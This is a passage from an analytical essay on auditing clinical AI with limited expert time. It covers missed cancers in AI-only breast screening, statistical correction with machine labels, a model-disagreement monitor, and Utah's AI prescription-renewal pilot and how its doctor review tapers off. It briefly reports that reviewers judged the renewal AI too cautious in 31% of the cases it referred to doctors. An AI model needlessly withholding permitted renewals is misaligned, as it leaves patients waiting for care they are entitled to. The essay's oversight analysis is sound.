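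Targeted review still produces false alarms. A reviewer with the same 95.2% specificity as the first reader in Google's British test would flag about 235 healthy women among the 4,900, or more if high-scoring images look more suspicious. The service would still have to examine about twelve women for every cancer it found. Reviewers will often see nothing on a high-scoring image, and Green Prophet notes that it is not yet clear how clinicians should respond. Further imaging might find a cancer earlier, but it might also cause unnecessary procedures and overdiagnosis.

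### Why some cases must still come from a random draw

Reviewers who read only high-scoring images never see a missed cancer with a very low score. For example, an update could make the AI overlook one type of tumour completely and add 44 visible misses a year, all outside the top 5% of scores. The reviewers would still find about 22 misses among the high-scoring images and conclude that nothing had changed.

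The service therefore also needs a random sample of the other 93,150 all-clears. If it re-reads 5,000 of them, it can estimate the total number of visible misses like this:

total ≈ T + (93,150 / 5,000) × R = T + 18.6 × R

T is the number of misses that reviewers find in the targeted group, where they read every case, and R is the number they find in the random sample. With 22 misses in the targeted group, the estimate is about 41 if the sample contains one miss and about 59 if it contains two. A missed cancer outside the targeted group has a 1 in 18.6 chance of being sampled and counts as 18.6 when it is, so on average it counts once. The estimate is therefore unbiased wherever the AI's errors lie, provided that reviewers recognise them. Horvitz and Thompson published the general rule in 1952: divide each finding by the probability that its case was selected.

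A service that skipped the weighting would find about 23 misses in 9,900 images, treat those images as typical, and conclude that the programme had about 230 visible misses a year instead of 44.

Weighting removes the bias, but the estimate is still imprecise, with a standard deviation of about 20 misses on a true total of 44. A random sample of 9,900 images would have the same standard deviation, because the gain in precision in the targeted group exactly offsets the loss from thinner sampling elsewhere. Reading fewer of the high-scoring images (about 1,900) and more of the others (about 8,100) would lower the standard deviation to 16. Targeting is a good way to find women who need further tests, but it is only slightly better than random sampling for measuring the AI.

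In the example of the overlooked tumour type, the random sample would contain an average of 3.5 visible misses instead of 1.2. If the service investigated whenever it found four or more, it would catch the fault in just under half of the years when it was present and raise a false alarm in about 3% of the years when it wasn't. The service could eventually detect the same fault more reliably from interval cancers. Because it has the AI's score for each of those women, it could also see that the new misses had low scores and then change which images it re-reads.

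### Correcting many machine labels with a few expert ones

Some researchers want to stretch expert time further by having another AI judge the cases and experts check a sample of its judgements. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), by Google staff and two outside specialists, sets out a scheme of this kind for general-purpose health AI, such as chatbots that discuss symptoms. It recommends starting with cheap automated tests, then having a language model grade answers against a written rubric, and then moving towards targeted expert assessment. The grading model should preferably come from a different model family than the AI it grades, and developers should validate its grades against human judgement.

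Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a way to do the correction statistically. The machine labels every case, and experts label a random sample without seeing the machine's answers. The estimate is

average machine label over all cases + average of (expert label − machine label) over the sample

The second part measures the machine's bias and removes it, so the method gives a valid estimate even if the machine is inaccurate. A more accurate machine makes the estimate more precise.

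For example, a hospital wants to know how often its AI is wrong on 20,000 chest X-rays. A language model marks 12% of the AI's results as errors. Experts check a random sample of 500 and find that the language model wrongly marked 4% of them as errors and missed errors in 1%. Subtracting the 3-point difference gives an estimated error rate of 9%, with a margin of error of about 2.0 points. With the 500 expert labels alone, the margin would have been 2.5 points, and the hospital would have needed about 790 labels to reach 2.0. If the language model had agreed with the experts on 99% of cases instead of 95%, combining its labels with the 500 expert labels would have given the same precision as about 3,400 expert labels alone.

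The method fails at estimating the number of misses, the problem that matters most in screening. Suppose a second AI re-reads the 98,050 all-clears and flags 1% of them, including 30 of the 44 visible misses. This would help the women concerned, but nearly all of the flags are false alarms, and each false alarm in the expert sample adds noise to the correction. With 5,000 expert readings, the standard deviation of the estimated number of misses would rise from about 29 to about 137. A later version of the method avoids this by giving the machine's labels less weight when they are less useful. Here it would give them almost no weight, so the estimate would be hardly better than with expert readings alone.

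Prediction-powered inference also corrects the machine's estimate only towards what the experts would have said. If radiologists overlook a kind of tumour, the corrected estimate will leave it out too.

### Labels that experts produce anyway

Radiologists already write down what they see on most scans. Coombs and colleagues use a language model to extract labels from radiology reports, so that a hospital can compare an AI's result with the radiologist's conclusion on thousands of cases without anyone rereading the scans. In the Royal College of Radiologists' audit plan for collapsed lungs, which is part of its guidance, software searches reports for the same purpose.

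These labels cost almost nothing because the hospital already pays for the reading. They are less useful if the radiologist has seen the AI's answer first. Like the reports that Assess-AI relies on, they would not exist for scans that an AI cleared without a radiologist reading them.

Automated extraction could help more with outcomes. Pathologists will keep writing biopsy reports, and a language model could identify new cancers as soon as the reports are written. Dutch hospitals had to retype such results from patients' records, and few did. Software that copied the results would have reduced the delay, though it would not have resolved the dispute over privacy law.

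### Other models as reviewers

*Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor developed at Stanford that compares an AI with five other models trained for the same task, in this case detecting bleeding in the brain. The test set had nearly 3,000 scans. Agreement ranges from 100%, when all five models agree with the AI, to 0%, when none does. At 0%, the monitor signals that the radiologist should look again or ask a colleague. The monitor needs only the AI's answer, so a hospital can use it on a commercial product whose inner workings the manufacturer keeps secret.

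When the AI reported a bleed, the warnings consistently improved accuracy, and the benefit clearly outweighed the false alarms no matter how common bleeds were among the patients. When it reported no bleed, the warnings helped modestly if bleeds were common, but the false alarms often outweighed the gains if bleeds were rare.

An all-clear in breast screening is a negative result for a rare disease, so this finding is discouraging. But Fang and colleagues were assessing warnings given to a radiologist at work, who loses time to each false one and comes to trust them less. A service with an AI as sole reader could use the same warnings to choose images for re-reading. If a monitor flagged 3% of the correct all-clears and 60% of the visible misses, it would list about 3,000 images containing about 26 missed cancers, or one in 110. A radiologist could read those images in a week or two. Nobody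 has shown that a monitor for mammograms would do this well.

Disagreement between models is informative only if they make different mistakes. If five models each missed 30% of cancers independently, all five would miss about one cancer in 400. In practice, some tumours are hard for every model. Fang and colleagues found that their monitor's errors were typically on scans that radiologists also find difficult, such as those with very faint bleeds or features that resemble bleeds. Complete agreement on a faint tumour could therefore mean that all six models missed it. A monitor trained on the same archive as the AI would be especially likely to share its blind spots. Fang and colleagues also found that performance differed by patients' sex, age and race.

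The monitor also needs expert work before anyone can use it, because its models learn from scans labelled for the particular task. The gains levelled off after about a quarter of the training data, so the amount of labelling may be manageable. Biopsies and cancer registries could supply many of the labels for mammograms.

An AI could also review interval cancers by re-reading the earlier mammograms and sorting visible tumours from invisible ones. At the detection rates in the UCLA review's studies, which ranged from 5% to 78%, it would identify between 2 and 34 of 44 visible cancers. A service that changed its reviewing AI could therefore see its count of visible misses jump even though the original reading of the mammograms had not changed. To prevent this, the service would have to keep the same reviewing AI for years and check it against radiologists on a sample. That hardly seems worthwhile,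 since 176 careful reviews of ten minutes each take a radiologist less than 30 hours a year.

### Review that starts complete and tapers off

Another way to limit expert work is to review every case at first, then fewer as good results accumulate. Utah is trying this with prescription renewals. Since January 2026, Doctronic has offered patients an AI that, for $4, renews existing prescriptions for about 190 medicines. It may not prescribe anything new or handle controlled drugs, and it passes doubtful cases to a doctor.

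The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases of review for prescription renewals. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors check every renewal afterwards. From then on, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Later accounts differ. Fortune (2026) and Deseret News (2026) put the first threshold at 250 renewals in each class of medicines, and Deseret News gives nine classes, or 2,250 renewals in total. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10% sample, whereas the agreement requires doctors to check every case.

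The difference matters because, by the rule of three, 250 renewals without a serious error are compatible with an error rate of up to 1.2%. With 2,250 renewals, the limit falls to 0.13%. The agreement lists what the company must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but the case-review plan sets no figure that the AI must reach before review is reduced. State officials wrote in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the AI must first show "consistent safety".

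That letter was a reply to the state's medical licensing board. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that 11 of the board's 14 members had called for an immediate suspension and complained that nobody had consulted them before the program started. The officials refused because a doctor was still checking every renewal. That was a fair answer at the time, but it will no longer apply once the checks taper off.

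In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, or 97% when a second doctor's approval also counted. A second doctor reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the figure. Nobody rechecked the 91% to see whether the first doctor had been too lenient. All these reviewers worked for Doctronic. They thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to a doctor, and the company says it can adjust the system to approve more.

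The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents and rates the disagreements between the AI and the doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives the latest figures, using data that journalists obtained from the state. Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the results for the state, and in 13 renewals both reviewers disagreed with the AI on safety grounds. If the AI completed all 13, they make up at least 2% of its completed renewals, and a larger share of the reviewed ones if the volunteers have read only some of them. These disagreements do not show that any patient was harmed.

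The reviewers may also lack the information they need to spot an error. Some medicines on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require blood tests. According to Nonalgorithmic, researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found no evidence in the public documents that the AI can see laboratory results. Doctors who rely on what the AI has gathered could approve a dose that a recent blood test would have ruled out. Outcomes could expose this, but the company has to report only the harm it becomes aware of, and it may not learn about a patient who falls ill and goes to a different doctor. The state has scheduled most of its outcome measures for later phases.

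Once the taper is complete, the sample is small. If serious errors rose from 1% to 2% of renewals, reviewers would need to read about 1,000 renewals to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. At the pace of the first nine months, 10% of the AI's completed renewals would be about seven a month, so reaching 1,000 would take 12 years. Even if the AI completed 1,000 renewals a month, it would take ten months.

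Factories solved part of this problem long ago. In 1943 Harold Dodge of Bell Laboratories published a plan in which inspectors check every item until they have passed a set number in a row, then check only a sample, and return to checking everything as soon as the sample contains a defect. Here is what happens if a service requires 250 correct decisions in a row and then samples 10%:

| Share of the AI's decisions that are wrong | Share that experts review in the long run |
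|---|---|
| 0.2% | 15% |
| 0.5% | 28% |
| 1% | 58% |
| 2% | 95% |

Under this combined approach, experts spend little time reviewing a good AI, and a bad one almost always gets full review. The Utah case-review plan, by contrast, has no automatic return to full review, although the state can change or cancel the pilot at any time.

Dodge's plan assumes that a reviewer recognises an error on sight and that errors are not too rare. In breast screening, errors among all-clears are too rare. A sound AI would have no visible misses in 250 all-clears 89% of the time, and an AI that missed twice as many cancers would have none 80% of the time, so passing would be almost no evidence that an AI is sound.

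Autonomous AI for eye and chest images has relied on testing before use, with expert judgments as the reference. In a trial that Abràmoff and colleagues published in 2018, an AI examined retinal photographs of people with diabetes at primary care clinics, and expert graders judged more detailed images of the same eyes. The pass marks, fixed in advance, were 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, and the AI reached 87.2% and 90.7% in 819 patients. The FDA then allowed it to be sold for use without a specialist. The trial had enough patients because about a quarter of them had the disease, whereas 819 women at a breast screening clinic would include five or six with cancer, too few for such a test.

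Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested an AI that would report normal chest X-rays by itself. It cleared 130 of 1,529 X-rays from Danish hospitals, and chest radiologists judged ten of those 130 abnormal. Its sensitivity was 99.1%, but one in 13 of its all-clears was wrong because most patients in the study had abnormal X-rays. A hospital that reduced expert review based on sensitivity alone would overlook this error rate.

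### Who does the remaining reading

For the programme of 100,000 screens, with an AI as sole reader, a mixture of outcomes and expert review might need this much reading each year:

| Task | Readings |
|---|---|
| The 5% of all-clears with the highest scores | 4,900 |
| A random sample of the other all-clears | 5,000 |
| Known cancers and AI recalls, mixed in to keep reviewers alert | 1,000 |
| Interval cancers, with as many healthy women for comparison | 350 |
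| Total | about 11,250 |

At the speeds in the German study, this takes 120 to 210 hours, a small part of one radiologist's year. Under the British minimum of 5,000 readings each, that is enough work to keep only two people in practice. If one left, the other would have nobody to settle doubtful cases with. Nine such programmes could share a national team of about 20, which would be much less vulnerable to one person leaving.

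The programme would also keep employing breast radiologists to examine the women it recalled, and some of them could do the reviewing. But they would mostly examine women in whom the AI had already marked a suspicious spot, which would not prepare them well for searching unmarked images.

A larger budget would probably be better spent on the random control group described earlier, in which two radiologists read the mammograms of 10% of the women without using the AI. This would bring the total to about 31,000 readings and keep six readers in practice. They would see cancers at the normal rate, which they would not when re-reading all-clears. The control group would also reduce the service's need for the random sample of all-clears.

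Funding this work is harder than finding the time for it. American providers receive no dedicated payment for monitoring AI. Fang and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring vendors to build in monitoring as a condition of deployment. They think an independent body may have to oversee the monitoring because vendors are reluctant to reveal how their products work. They also suggest that the American College of Radiology add real-time monitoring to its accreditation of hospitals' imaging.

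In Utah, the company paid the first reviewers, and volunteers are doing the second review. The state told Reason that it was exploring a role for third-party auditors (*Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment*, 2026), but a $4 renewal leaves little money for them. A three-minute check by a doctor at $150 an hour would cost $7.50, nearly twice the price of the service. Checking a 10% sample would cost 75 cents per renewal. The company therefore has a strong financial reason to end full review as early as it can, so someone without that interest should set the pass mark and choose the reviewers.
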